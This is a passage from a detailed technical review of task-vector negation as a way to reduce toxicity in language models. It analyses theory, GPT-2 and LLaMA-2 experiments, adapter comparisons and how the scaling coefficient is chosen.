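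For behaviour that a model already shows strongly, they recommend gradient ascent instead. Gradient ascent alone destroyed the models they tried it on. But moving the original image classifiers only part of the way towards the gradient-ascent version gave a better trade-off between forgetting the task and keeping ImageNet accuracy than negation did.

### What the theory papers prove

Two later papers try to prove that task arithmetic works. In *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analysed a one-layer transformer, much smaller than GPT-2, that sorts inputs into two classes. Each task has its own pattern, and an input's label depends on whether the pattern or its opposite appears more often among the tokens. The quantity α measures how much the patterns of two tasks point in the same direction. It is positive for aligned tasks, where learning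 one helps with the other, 0 for irrelevant tasks, and negative for contradictory ones.

They add the task vector for a skill they want to keep and subtract λ times the task vector for a skill they want to remove. If the tasks are irrelevant to each other, they prove that this removes the second skill and keeps the first, with an error on the first that grows in proportion to λ. Subtraction also works for contradictory tasks, up to a limit on λ that depends on α. For aligned tasks, the theorem gives no guarantee for subtraction. It covers only leaving the second vector out or adding a small amount of it, and only if α is not too close to 1.

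Their experiment with coloured digits shows the same split. They trained an image model to tell odd digits from even ones on two datasets where colour was a clue to the answer, and varied how that clue differed between the datasets.

| Relation between the tasks | Best λ for forgetting | Accuracy on the task to keep | Accuracy on the task to forget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | 0.6 | 95.0 | 50.3 |
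| Aligned | 0 | 95.2 | 90.5 |
| Contradictory | 1.0 | 94.2 | 5.0 |

With two classes, 50 percent is chance. For the aligned pair, no strength of subtraction removed one skill while keeping the other.

This result may matter less for detoxification, even though insults and polite sentences both require grammar, spelling and some knowledge of the subject. Li and colleagues start from random weights, so each task vector has to contain everything its task requires. GPT-2 could already produce English before anyone fine-tuned it on toxic comments. Most of what polite and abusive sentences share is therefore in the original weights, and τ should contain mainly what is particular to the comments. The theorem also involves adding a task vector for the skill to keep, which detoxification doesn't do.

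Their result on compression is more directly useful because it gives some support for using LoRA. They prove that a task vector keeps these properties when a rank-1 matrix replaces each weight change. They attribute the low rank to their setting, where a single pattern identifies each task, and expect a task with more patterns to need a higher rank. Toxic language surely has more than one such pattern. They also report that an unlearning experiment on Phi-1.5, a language model with 1.3 billion weights, agreed with the theory.

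The other paper comes closer to the first-order argument but stops short of negation as detoxification uses it. Sun and Raskutti (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-Tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-Random Initialization*, study why a few epochs of fine-tuning are enough, and apply their results to task vectors. They define the negated model by their equation 23:

negated weights = fine-tuned weights − τ

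By the definition of τ, the right-hand side is the original weights, so their theorem about negation shows only that the original model has a larger expected error on the task than the fine-tuned model does. Detoxification needs a model that is less toxic than the original, and the theorem doesn't cover any point beyond the original weights.

Their other results could be extended to cover subtraction. They prove that a sufficiently wide transformer is nearly linear in its weights during fine-tuning, even when it starts from a pre-trained model. Suppose that linearity also holds when the weights move in the opposite direction, and that fine-tuning reaches its target exactly. If the original model's output falls short of the target by D, then subtracting λτ moves the output a further λD away. The error becomes (1 + λ)D, so the squared error grows by a factor of (1 + λ)², which is 2.25 at λ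 = 0.5.

The extension would still apply only to a network that outputs a single number, and it would show that the edited model gets worse at the target task, not whether it keeps its other abilities. To address those other abilities, Sun and Raskutti assume that the tasks are unrelated in a precise mathematical sense, and they use this assumption only for adding task vectors. Their task-vector experiments, on the language model GPT-Neo, also cover only addition.

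## How much did toxicity fall in GPT-2, and did model size or adapter type matter?

Ilharco and colleagues reported in December 2022 that negation cut the toxic generation rate of GPT-2 Large from 4.8 percent to 0.8 percent. The rate fell less in GPT-2 Medium, and it fell so little in GPT-2 Small that the change could be due to chance. Six months later, Zhang and colleagues repeated the edit on GPT-2 Large and found that a negated LoRA adapter removed more toxicity than negated full fine-tuning and raised perplexity less.

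Each of these rates comes from 1,000 outputs, so 0.8 percent means eight toxic outputs and 0.1 percent means one. All the outputs start from the same opening words, and Detoxify is the only tool used to classify them as toxic.

### The 2022 experiment

Ilharco and colleagues edited three sizes of GPT-2, with about 124 million, 355 million and 774 million weights. For each size, they used the largest λ that raised perplexity by at most 0.5. The table gives the percentage of toxic outputs.

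| Model | Original | Toxic copy | Random vector | Negated | Perplexity, original | Perplexity, negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3.7 | 62.9 | 3.2 | 2.5 | 25.2 | 25.3 |
| Medium | 4.3 | 54.5 | 4.2 | 1.8 | 18.5 | 18.9 |
| Large | 4.8 | 57 | 4.8 | 0.8 | 16.4 | 16.9 |

After five epochs of training on toxic comments, GPT-2 went from rarely writing abuse to writing it more than half the time. The original models produced only 37 to 48 toxic outputs per thousand, so that was the most negation could remove.

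As a control for the direction of the edit, the researchers added a random vector to GPT-2 Large. For each layer, they drew random numbers from a normal distribution and rescaled them to the same overall magnitude as that layer's part of τ. Adding this vector did not change the toxic generation rate, the average toxicity score or the perplexity.

They ran two more baselines on GPT-2 Large.

| Edit to GPT-2 Large | Toxic outputs (%) | Average toxicity score | Perplexity |
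|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8 | 0.06 | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuning on clean comments | 1.8 | 0.03 | 17.2 |
| Gradient ascent on toxic comments | 0.0 | 0.45 | above 10¹⁰ |
| Negation | 0.8 | 0.01 | 16.9 |

Gradient ascent made the largest model useless, raising its perplexity to at least 200,000 times what random guessing would give. None of its thousand outputs counted as toxic, yet their average toxicity score was 0.45, far above the original model's 0.06, so Detoxify seems to have given middling scores to gibberish. Gradient ascent also drove perplexity above 10¹⁰ in the two smaller models, but their average toxicity score was 0.00.

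Fine-tuning on clean comments came closer to matching negation. The researchers trained on comments from Civil Comments with a toxicity label below 0.2. This left 18 toxic outputs in a thousand, against 8 for negation, and raised perplexity by 0.8, compared with 0.5. The difference in toxic outputs is on the edge of what chance would produce. The perplexity difference is clearer. A plausible cause is that training on clean news comments still pulls the model towards news comments and away from encyclopedia prose.

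The comparison slightly favours negation, though. The researchers chose λ to keep the negated model within the perplexity limit, but they report only one version of the clean-text model, which exceeds that limit. Moving the original weights only part of the way towards the clean-text model would probably have raised perplexity less and removed less toxicity. Including that version would have made the comparison fairer.

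### Do larger models respond better?

Ilharco and colleagues conclude that task vectors work better in larger models. Negation removed 32 percent of the toxic outputs in GPT-2 Small, 58 percent in Medium and 83 percent in Large.

Some of this could be luck because there were so few toxic outputs. The table therefore gives z, a standard measure calculated here from the published counts. It is the difference between two rates divided by how much such a difference typically varies from sample to sample. Chance alone produces a z above 2 or below −2 about one time in twenty. The table also gives a 95 percent confidence interval for the share of toxic outputs removed.

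| Model | Toxic outputs before | Toxic outputs after | z | Share removed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 37 | 25 | 1.5 | 32% | −11% to 59% |
| Medium | 43 | 18 | 3.3 | 58% | 28% to 76% |
| Large | 48 | 8 | 5.4 | 83% | 65% to 92% |

The drops in Medium and Large would almost certainly appear again in a new sample of a thousand outputs, but the drop in Small might not. Even the random vector reduced Small's toxic outputs from 37 to 32, nearly half the reduction from negation.

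A similar check on the trend gives a z of about 3.1 for the gap between Small and Large, so sampling chance is unlikely to explain it. The evidence for gaps between neighbouring sizes is weaker, with a z of 1.3 between Small and Medium and 2.0 between Medium and Large.

These checks only account for randomness in sampling outputs, but every row also depends on one fine-tuning run and one choice of λ. The repeat experiment gives some idea of how much that matters. When Zhang and colleagues negated full fine-tuning in GPT-2 Large with the same training settings, toxic outputs fell from 58 to 20 in a thousand. That 66 percent reduction is closer to the original experiment's 58 percent for Medium than to its 83 percent for Large.

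The limit on perplexity was also proportionally stricter for Small than for Large, since the allowed rise of 0.5 is 2 percent of Small's perplexity and 3 percent of Large's. Small's perplexity rose by only 0.1, either because the next λ on the grid exceeded the limit or because Small had already reached λ = 1, the largest value tried. In the second case, a stronger edit might have removed more toxicity. The published tables for the three sizes don't list the λ values, so we can't tell which happened.

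The image classifiers in the same paper show a similar trend. Negation removed about 50 percent of the accuracy on the target tasks in ViT-B/32, 61 percent in ViT-B/16 and 71 percent in ViT-L/14, while ImageNet accuracy fell by 2.5 to 2.9 percentage points in each model. These figures are better evidence than the GPT-2 rates because each is an average over eight tasks. But ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16 have almost the same number of weights and differ mainly in how finely they divide the image, so weight count can't explain the step from 50 to 61 percent.

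There is a theoretical reason to expect model size to have some effect. Sun and Raskutti proved that a sufficiently wide transformer is nearly linear in its weights during fine-tuning, and GPT-2 Large is wider than Small (1,280 numbers per token instead of 768). If the extra width makes the linear approximation more accurate, a larger λ should do less damage. Nobody has tested this explanation on the GPT-2 results, and three models from one family, each edited at its own λ, can't establish a general rule about size.

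### Harder prompts

The opening "I don't care if this is controversial" only mildly encourages abusive text. Ilharco and colleagues also tested the edited models on RealToxicityPrompts, using 1,200 prompts from its "challenging" subset and 1,000 random prompts from the full set. As is standard for that test, they generated 25 outputs per prompt and scored them with Perspective. They plotted expected maximum toxicity against perplexity on WikiText-103 for each λ.

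Toxicity fell on both sets of prompts. In GPT-2 Large, it dropped as λ increased, while perplexity hardly changed. The researchers published these results only as curves, and wrote that "there is still significant headroom for improvement", especially on the challenging prompts.

Gehman and colleagues, who built this test in 2020, found that unedited GPT-2 had an expected maximum toxicity of 0.75 on toxic prompts and 0.51 on non-toxic ones. At least one of the 25 continuations was toxic for 88 percent of the toxic prompts and 48 percent of the non-toxic ones. Further training on clean web text lowered these shares to 59 and 23 percent. Training the model with a label for toxic or non-toxic text in front of some documents only lowered them to 84 and 44 percent.

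Negation could remove most toxic outputs and still look weak on this measure. Suppose a hostile prompt produces toxic text 30 percent of the time, and negation divides that rate by six, as it did for GPT-2 Large on the single opening. The new rate is 5 percent, but the chance that at least one of 25 continuations is toxic is still 1 − 0.95²⁵, or about 72 percent. For a milder prompt whose rate falls from 4.8 to 0.8 percent, that chance falls from about 71 to 18 percent. So a lot of toxicity would remain on the challenging set even if the edit worked equally well on every prompt.

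### Full fine-tuning against adapters

In June 2023, Zhang and colleagues compared three kinds of toxic fine-tuning on GPT-2 Large under the same limit on perplexity: full fine-tuning, LoRA, and (IA)³. They sampled each token from the 50 most probable ones. The original model had a toxic generation rate of 5.8 percent, an average toxicity score of 0.10, and a perplexity of 16.44.

| Fine-tuning method | Toxic copy: toxic outputs (%) | Toxic copy: perplexity | λ | Negated: toxic outputs (%) | Negated: average score | Negated: perplexity |
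|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 50.2 | 16.46 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.04 | 16.94 |
| LoRA | 34.3 | 17.00 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 16.67 |
| (IA)³ | 20.5 | 17.33 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.03 | 16.92 |

The model produced one toxic output with LoRA, nine with (IA)³ and 20 with full fine-tuning. The difference between LoRA and full fine-tuning is far larger than sampling chance would produce, and the difference between LoRA and (IA)³ probably isn't chance either. The evidence for a difference between (IA)³ and full fine-tuning is weaker, falling right around the usual significance threshold in a test suited to such small counts.

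The LoRA model still wrote fluent English. In one published sample, it continued the line about controversy by describing a festival where children can enjoy art from around the world, and mentioned a demand for works about resilience, equality, family and unity. This is very unlike a comment thread, which may suggest that the edit moved the model away from argument in general as well as from abuse, though a couple of samples aren't enough to tell.

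The full fine-tuning result partly matches the 2022 one. The original model's toxicity rates, 5.8 percent in the repeat and 4.8 percent in 2022, are within chance of each other, and the perplexities before and after the edit agree closely. But the toxic copy produced toxic text 50.2 percent of the time instead of 57, a gap too large to come from sampling alone, and the negated model produced 20 toxic outputs instead of 8. Ilharco and colleagues don't state their cutoff for a toxic output or how they sampled tokens, so differences there could explain some of the discrepancy. The repeat confirms that the method works on GPT-2 Large, but it found a threefold reduction in toxicity, which suggests that the sixfold reduction in the first paper is at the favourable end.

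Zhang and colleagues hypothesize that adapters do better because they modify far fewer parameters, so negating them is less likely to disrupt unrelated abilities. Their results only partly support this. In GPT-2 Large, LoRA trained about 1.5 million parameters, while (IA)³ trained about 280,000, one multiplier for each attention key, attention value and feed-forward activation. If having fewer parameters were what mattered, (IA)³ should have beaten LoRA, but it left more toxicity and raised perplexity twice as much.

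LoRA trains few parameters, but the product BA of its two trained matrices changes every entry in the query and value matrices. In GPT-2 Large, that is about 118 million weights, or 15 percent of the model. LoRA mostly restricts the form of the change, since the update to each query and value matrix has rank at most eight, and its location, since the feed-forward layers stay fixed.

The toxic copies are harder to reconcile with the hypothesis. Learning to write toxic comments raised perplexity on Wikipedia text by 0.56 for the LoRA model and 0.89 for the (IA)³ model, but by only 0.02 for the fully fine-tuned model. Yet subtracting the learned weights raised perplexity less with LoRA than with full fine-tuning.

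We can interpret this by applying the curve from the last section, with slope s and curvature c, to the logarithm of perplexity. The toxic copy and the negated model then give two equations for s and c.

| Fine-tuning method | Slope s | Curvature c |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | −0.040 | 0.041 |
| LoRA | 0.010 | 0.024 |
| (IA)³ | −0.010 | 0.063 |

A negative slope means that a small step towards the toxic copy slightly improves the model's predictions of Wikipedia text, so a small step away worsens them. Full fine-tuning has by far the most negative slope. Its task vector seems to include something useful for predicting text in general, which negation also subtracts. LoRA's slope is slightly positive, so subtracting the adapter barely worsens the model's predictions until the step is large enough for the curvature to dominate. LoRA also has the lowest curvature of the three.

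A curve with two unknowns can always be fitted to two points, so the fit needs a separate check. It predicts a perplexity of 17.08 both for full fine-tuning at λ = 0.6 and for (IA)³ at λ = 0.7. Both predictions are over the limit of 16.94, which is consistent with the researchers having stopped one step lower in each case. This is a weak check, though a wrong curve could have predicted a perplexity under the limit.

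On this reading, LoRA does better because its weight change contains less of what the model uses for ordinary text, and the number of weights changed matters less. It is unclear why LoRA's weight change would have this property. The runs also differed in learning rate, number of epochs and batch size, and at λ = 1 LoRA had raised perplexity by less than half the allowed amount. A comparison that varied only the adapter's rank would separate these explanations better. The researchers caution that their full fine-tuning results are only a reference point, because they set out to study adapters.

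A larger increase in toxicity from fine-tuning also did not lead to a larger reduction from negation. Full fine-tuning raised the toxic generation rate by 44 points, and negating it lowered the original model's rate by 3.8 points. LoRA raised the rate by 28.5 points, and negating it lowered the original model's rate by 5.7 points, nearly to zero.

Daheim, Möllenhoff and colleagues (2023), in *Model Merging by Uncertainty-Based Gradient Matching*, explain more generally what goes wrong when one subtracts weights. Ideally, removing a dataset would produce the same model as training without it. They show that the error from simple subtraction depends on how much the gradients of the training losses differ between the models involved. Task arithmetic doesn't correct for this mismatch because it applies one λ to every weight. Their method scales the change in each weight using an estimate of how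 sharply the loss curves in that direction, and they report consistent gains on language and image models. If they are right, the effect of an edit depends on which weights it changes and how sensitive the loss is to them, so the number of changed weights would be only a rough proxy.

### Tests with other toxic text

Li, Davies and Nadeau (2023) independently tested negation on GPT-2 Small in *Circuit Breaking*, as a baseline for their own method, which removes a behaviour by cutting connections inside the model. They describe GPT-2 Small as a network of 158 parts, mostly attention heads, joined by 11,611 connections. A training procedure searches for a small set of connections whose removal makes toxic text less likely without affecting ordinary text.

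They took their toxic text from the Politically Incorrect board of the forum 4chan, keeping posts that Perspective scored above 0.9. They prompted each model with toxic text and scored its continuation with Detoxify. They also measured each model's loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity, on ordinary web text. The "worst prompts" in the table are those whose continuation by the original model scored above 0.9.

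| Version of GPT-2 Small | Average toxicity score | Average on the worst prompts | Loss on web text | Loss on web text after toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.453 | 0.944 | 4.264 | 4.617 |
| Negation | 0.351 | 0.631 | 4.427 | 4.731 |
| 12 connections cut | 0.328 | 0.567 | 4.280 | 4.623 |
| 84 connections cut | 0.280 | 0.441 | 4.180 | 4.515 |
| Joint fine-tuning | 0.009 | 0.008 | 4.240 | 7.402 |
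| Gradient ascent | 0.015 | 0.013 | 15.287 | 18.415 |

Negation lowered the average toxicity score by 23 percent, and by 33 percent on the worst prompts. It also raised the model's loss on web text by 0.163, which increased perplexity by about 18 percent. In the 2022 experiment, the same model's perplexity rose by less than half a percent. Negation removed less toxicity here than in the larger GPT-2 models. It also did considerable damage, while cutting 12 connections removed slightly more toxicity with almost no damage.

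The drop on the worst prompts probably overstates the effect of every method in the table. The researchers picked these prompts because the original model had responded to them with highly toxic text. If the continuations are random samples, a second set from the unedited model would also have an average toxicity below 0.944.

Li, Davies and Nadeau write that their 12-connection version beats task arithmetic on every measure. It does in the four columns above, but task arithmetic did better at raising the loss on held-out toxic text, which was also one of their stated aims. It raised that loss from 4.954 to 5.357, while the 12 cuts raised it to 5.027. Part of task arithmetic's increase came from general damage to the model, since it made all text harder to predict.

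The baseline comparison may not have been fair. The paper describes adding the negated task vector without a scaling coefficient, which would mean λ = 1, and mentions no limit on perplexity. A smaller λ would have preserved more fluency but removed less toxicity. Full fine-tuning in GPT-2 Large exceeded its perplexity limit well before λ = 1, so a smaller model at λ = 1 could easily lose this much fluency.

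Joint fine-tuning is a more careful form of gradient ascent that raises the loss on toxic text while keeping it low on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text. It nearly eliminated toxicity and did no harm on web text overall. But the model's loss on web text that followed a toxic passage rose from 4.617 to 7.402, which multiplies perplexity by about 16. The model seems to have learned to predict text poorly after seeing toxic text. Negation, which doesn't train on this trade-off, raised the same loss by only 0.114. The difference matters for a chatbot that has to reply sensibly to an abusive user.

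In *UniDetox*, Lu, Isonuma and colleagues (2025) ran a later comparison on GPT-2 XL, the largest version, which has about 1.5 billion weights. They fine-tuned it for three epochs on 25,150 examples of hate speech about gender, sexual orientation, race and religion. They tested on ToxiGen, a set of texts that imply hostility towards social groups, and included prompts about physical and mental disability, which the toxic training examples did not cover. The model wrote 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each prompt, and the researchers counted those with a Detoxify score above 0.5.

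Negation was again a baseline for another method, though a closely related one. Instead of subtracting τ, Lu and colleagues use the original and toxic models to write new text, and then fine-tune on that. They favour text x with a high score

s(x) = log p(original) − log p(toxic) ≈ −τ · ∇log p(original)

where each p is the probability that the model gives to x. The approximation on the right is the first-order expansion from the last section. It means that the text with the highest scores is the text whose training gradient points most nearly in the direction of −τ. Fine-tuning on it therefore moves the weights roughly where negation would move them. Text sampled this way tends to be ungrammatical, so they also exclude any token whose probability in the original model is below a set fraction of the most probable token's.

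They report that this removed more toxicity than negation while preserving language ability, and that it outperformed the version of *DExperts* that uses only an anti-expert. One possible reason is that the extra filter keeps the training text close to what the original model would write, whereas negation relies only on a small λ to keep the edited model close to ordinary English.

In all of these comparisons, the researchers who ran the test also developed the competing method, so they had more reason to tune it than the baseline. Lu and colleagues did choose the settings for their methods on 896 validation examples, separate from the 940 they tested on. They found that the best balance between toxicity and fluency required a different setting in each model, so a λ chosen for GPT-2 XL can't simply be reused in other models.

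## How is the scaling coefficient chosen, and what happens when it is too large?

A larger λ removes more toxicity but also does more damage to the rest of the model. The usual rule fixes how much damage is acceptable and takes the largest λ that stays within that limit. Ilharco and colleagues used it for GPT-2, and Zhang and colleagues adopted it for adapters:

1. Measure the original model's perplexity on WikiText-103.
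2. Build an edited model for each λ from 0 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1.
3. Measure the perplexity of each edited model on the same text.
4. Discard every λ that raises perplexity by more than 0.5.
5. Keep the largest λ that remains.

The perplexity budget is the allowed rise of 0.5. The table shows an example selection with invented values for seven of the eleven candidates.

| λ | Perplexity | Rise | Toxic outputs per thousand |
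|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0 | 0 | 50 |
| 0.2 | 20.1 | 0.1 | 36 |
| 0.4 | 20.2 | 0.2 | 24 |
| 0.5 | 20.3 | 0.3 | 18 |
| 0.6 | 20.4 | 0.4 | 14 |
| 0.7 | 20.6 | 0.6 | 11 |
| 1.0 | 21.4 | 1.4 | 4 |

The rule picks λ = 0.6. At 0.7 the model would write three fewer toxic outputs, but its perplexity would exceed the limit of 20.5. The rule doesn't use the toxic output counts in the last column, so if they had already reached zero at λ = 0.4, it would still pick 0.6 and double the rise in perplexity without reducing toxic outputs any further.

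The rule makes methods easier to compare. If every method has the same perplexity limit, the one that leaves the least toxicity is the best on these two measures.

### The values that researchers chose

Zhang and colleagues published a λ for each of their edits.

| Edit | λ | Rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, full fine-tuning | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| GPT-2 Large, LoRA | 1.0 | 0.23 |
| GPT-2 Large, (IA)³ | 0.6 | 0.48 |
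| Alpaca-LoRA | 0.4 | – |

They state the perplexity budget rule only for GPT-2. For Alpaca-LoRA, they searched the same grid of values but judged the edited model by its toxicity and helpfulness and reported no perplexity.

LoRA's λ of 1.0 was the largest value in the grid, and it had raised perplexity by less than half of the allowed amount. The curve fitted to LoRA's perplexities in the GPT-2 comparison reaches the limit at a λ of about 1.35, so a longer grid would probably have given 1.3. This would hardly have changed the toxicity result, since only one output in a thousand was still toxic at 1.0.

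Something similar may explain the weak result for GPT-2 Small in the 2022 experiment. Its λ is unpublished, but if the rule had stopped at a value below 1, the same kind of curve, drawn through the perplexities of the original, toxic and negated versions, would put the next grid step at 25.4 or 25.5, whichever λ one assumes. That is well below the limit of 25.7, so the rule would have continued. More likely, the model reached λ = 1 with most of the allowed increase in perplexity unused. In that case, the end of the grid limited the edit, and part of the apparent advantage of larger models comes from the grid.

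For image classifiers, Ilharco and colleagues tried λ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05 and kept the largest value at which the model retained at least 95 percent of its original accuracy on ImageNet. Their largest model started at 75.5 percent, so the minimum allowed was 71.7 percent.

This rule also does not take into account how well the model still performs the skill being removed. The largest model ended with 2.7 percent accuracy on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, while its ImageNet accuracy was still 74.9 percent. Random guessing among ten digits would give about 10 percent, so the model could still distinguish the digits but had learned to give wrong answers. A smaller λ would have been enough to reduce its accuracy to chance.

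### Why a λ from one study doesn't fit another

The edit subtracts λτ, so λ alone doesn't determine how far the weights move. Suppose two teams fine-tune the same model on the same comments, and the second team's higher learning rate moves every weight twice as far. The first team then gets the same model with λ = 1 as the second gets with λ = 0.5. The size of τ also depends on the number of epochs and, for LoRA, on the rank and on which matrices have adapters. Zhang and colleagues changed nearly all of these settings between full fine-tuning and LoRA, so their λ values of 0.5 for full fine-tuning and 1.0 for LoRA don't show that LoRA tolerates an edit twice as strong.

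This may partly explain why negation barely changed GPT-2 Small's perplexity in the 2022 experiment but did so much damage when Li, Davies and Nadeau tried it with 4chan posts, even though both edits probably used λ = 1.

Reporting the length of λτ as well as λ would help when comparing two runs on the same data, where the directions should be similar. Length isn't enough in general, because damage to the model also depends on the vector's direction. A random vector as long as τ left GPT-2 Large's perplexity unchanged.

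The evidence on how training affects τ comes from experiments on image models that add task vectors rather than subtract them. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned their largest classifier on MNIST and on EuroSAT at several learning rates, then added the two task vectors to the original model. Higher learning rates lowered the accuracy of the separately fine-tuned models, and lowered that of the combined model more steeply. One plausible reason for the steeper drop is that a high learning rate moves the weights further, to where the straight-line approximation is worse. Ilharco and colleagues recommend more caution with the learning rate when the fine-tuned weights will be used for task arithmetic.

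They also saved task vectors at intermediate points during fine-tuning and measured the cosine similarity (which compares direction and ignores length) between each one and the final vector. The intermediate vectors quickly came to point the same way as the final one, and the accuracy from adding them levelled off after a few hundred of the 2,000 steps.

If toxic fine-tuning behaves the same way, most of the roughly 5,000 updates in the GPT-2 experiment were unnecessary, because longer training would mainly lengthen τ, and a larger λ does that without extra training. Nobody has published a test of this for a negated toxicity vector, though it would only require saving a few checkpoints.

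The random seed seems to matter less. Ilharco and colleagues trained five MNIST models and five EuroSAT models that differed only in their seeds, and all 25 pairings gave similar accuracy. They caution that language models may vary more.

### Is half a point of perplexity the right limit?

The fixed limit of 0.5 lets perplexity rise by 3 percent in GPT-2 Large but only 2 percent in GPT-2 Small, and the percentage is higher still for stronger models. For a model with a perplexity of 5 on the same text, a rise of 0.5 would be 10 percent, adding about three times as much loss as the limit allowed in GPT-2 Large. A percentage limit would allow every model the same increase in loss, because equal percentage rises in perplexity mean equal rises in loss.

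The measured perplexity also depends on how much context the model sees. Ilharco and colleagues ran GPT-2 over the text in windows of 1,024 tokens, moving forward 512 tokens at a time. Shorter windows would usually give higher perplexities, which would change what a limit of 0.5 means.

A more serious problem is that the budget is measured only on encyclopedia text. This was reasonable for GPT-2, which does little besides continue text, but a model that reasons or follows instructions could lose those abilities without exceeding the budget.

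In image models, an edit can pass on one control task and fail on another. Park and Cho ran ordinary weight subtraction at λ = 1 as a baseline for their own method. Averaged over 32 combinations of model and task, accuracy on the removed task fell from 58.3 to 28.2 percent. Accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 71.5 to 70.0 percent, which passes the 95 percent rule. Accuracy on CIFAR-100, another general image set, fell from 77.0 to 63.5 percent, which is 83 percent of the original and fails the rule.

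The joint fine-tuning that Li, Davies and Nadeau tested on GPT-2 Small would also have stayed within a budget set on ordinary text, even though it damaged the model's predictions after a toxic passage.

Perplexity can also miss errors that build up as a model writes, because it is measured with the model predicting each token from the real preceding text. When the model writes its own reply, each mistake becomes part of the text it continues from, so small errors can accumulate. *Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found a similar mismatch in a model that produces a robot's movements from camera images and a written instruction. Adding two skills' task vectors made the robot fail at everything, while subtracting one skill's vector left a control skill mostly working. Yet the loss on recorded demonstrations, which is measured one step at a time like perplexity,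 rose less for the first edit than for the second. This was checked on only one pair of skills, and it may not carry over to chatbots, but it is a good reason to test an edited model on the text it generates.

### What happens as λ grows

Park and Cho varied the negation strength λ in four image-text models. Their edit changes only the last layer, so the exact values don't apply to subtracting a full task vector. As λ increased, accuracy at first fell steeply on the removed task and stayed nearly flat on both control tasks. Beyond λ = 1, accuracy on all three fell at about the same rate, which means the edit was damaging the model generally.

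Returns were already diminishing before that point. Across 240 combinations of models and tasks, raising λ from 0 to 0.5 lowered accuracy by 23.0 points on the target task and 1.0 point on CIFAR-100. Raising it from 0.5 to 1 lowered them by another 12.2 and 3.5 points, respectively. Near complete erasure, the last eight points of forgetting came with a 25-point loss on the control.

Performance collapsed more abruptly in the robot experiments. Wang and colleagues took a model that could perform ten tasks with a simulated robot arm, such as opening a drawer, and subtracted the task vectors one at a time. At a strength of 1.0, this suppressed seven of the ten targeted tasks. For five of those seven, the other tasks kept 57.8 percent of their original success rate on average. For the other two, every task collapsed along with the target. The remaining three tasks needed a strength of at least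 1.25 to be suppressed. At 1.5, the robot failed at all ten tasks, whichever vector was subtracted. Any usable range of strengths for those three tasks is therefore at most about 0.25 wide.

They chose the smallest strength that reduced the target skill to zero successes, whereas a perplexity budget sets the largest strength allowed. They broke ties by how well the other skills did. For the drawer skill this gave 0.75, at which three control skills succeeded about 75 percent of the time. At 1.0 the drawer skill still had zero successes, but the controls succeeded only 38 percent of the time.

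They then tested each chosen strength on starting positions not used to choose it, with 20 attempts per skill. All five suppressed skills stayed at zero successes. Results for the other nine skills were mixed.

| Skill removed | Chosen strength | Success that the other nine skills kept, on average | Success rate of the worst-hit skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the drawer) | 0.75 | 78% | 35% |
| 2 | 1.0 | 65% | 0% |
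| 3 | 1.0 | 48% | 0% |
| 5 | 1.0 | 65% | 0% |
| 6 | 1.25 | 4% | 0% |

The average across the five edits was 52 percent. The last row shows that this rule puts no limit on damage, since it allowed an edit that removed skill 6 along with nearly everything else. The perplexity budget limits damage but doesn't require checking whether a gentler edit would be enough. For detoxification, the two rules would be easy to combine by choosing the smallest λ that brings the toxic generation rate below a set level, then rejecting it if performance on any control task drops too much.

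The robot results probably overstate the danger for GPT-2. Most come from a single training run in a simulator, and the ten skills share one arm and many of the same movements. The experiment also subtracted each vector from a model already trained on all ten skills, whereas detoxification usually subtracts τ from the model as it was before toxic fine-tuning. But the study tested every other skill after each edit, while the GPT-2 experiments had only one control task.

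Subtracting several vectors at once was worse. Wang and colleagues divided the coefficient by the square root of the number of skills removed, to keep the total change about the same size. Success on the control skills still fell to 10 percent with two skills removed, and with three or more the robot could do nothing. A developer who wants to remove toxicity and another behaviour shouldn't assume that two values of λ that are safe separately are also safe together.

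### One coefficient for the whole model?

Ilharco and colleagues used one scaling coefficient, λ, for the whole model, while Daheim and colleagues' method in effect gives each weight its own. Zhang and colleagues list having to tune λ as a limitation of their method and leave calculating it automatically to future work.

The robot study provides some evidence on whether different parts of a model need different coefficients. For the drawer skill, subtracting the vector only from the part that processes images and language suppressed the skill as much as subtracting it everywhere, so the coefficient for the part that produces movements could have been zero. Subtracting the vector only from the movement part left the success rate at 80 percent.

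Restricting the subtraction to any one band of layers within the language model was less helpful, as the target skill kept 91 percent of its success on average. Each band holds only part of τ, so these edits were also smaller, and a larger coefficient on one band might have worked.

Wang and colleagues also tried to predict an edit's outcome without running the robot. The average similarity between the skills' task vectors didn't predict which other skills would survive. A score computed from a small sample of inputs ranked the skills within one group of tasks by how easily subtraction suppressed them, but the cut-off that worked for that group didn't reliably work for other groups.

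## Does it carry over to LLaMA base models?

On the published evidence, the method carries over only in part. Plain negation subtracts the whole task vector, whereas several newer methods filter the vector first. In one test on LLaMA-2-7B, a base model with about 7 billion weights, nine times as many as GPT-2 Large, plain negation cut toxicity on hard prompts by two thirds. However, it barely changed a second toxicity measure and made the model worse at reasoning and at predicting ordinary text. In another test, it had almost no effect.

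### The LLaMA-2 result and where it came from

In *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing*, Damirchi, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2025) propose one of these filtering methods and compare it with plain negation on LLaMA-2-7B. They conclude that plain task vectors can't reduce toxicity effectively without harming the model's other skills. But they copied the plain-negation results, along with the other baselines, from a table in *Model Surgery* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024), so the two papers report the same plain-negation experiment.

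All results in the table are percentages except perplexity. Lower is better for the two toxicity tests and perplexity, and higher is better for the rest.

| Test | Original | Plain negation | Model Surgery | Filtered negation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen (toxicity) | 79.1 | 73.1 | 39.9 | 32.1 |
| RealToxicityPrompts (toxicity) | 51.4 | 17.3 | 5.17 | 5.90 |
| GSM8K (school maths problems) | 14.6 | 14.7 | 14.4 | 14.9 / 14.5 |
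| BBH (hard reasoning tasks) | 39.0 | 30.1 | 37.7 | 37.8 / 36.3 |
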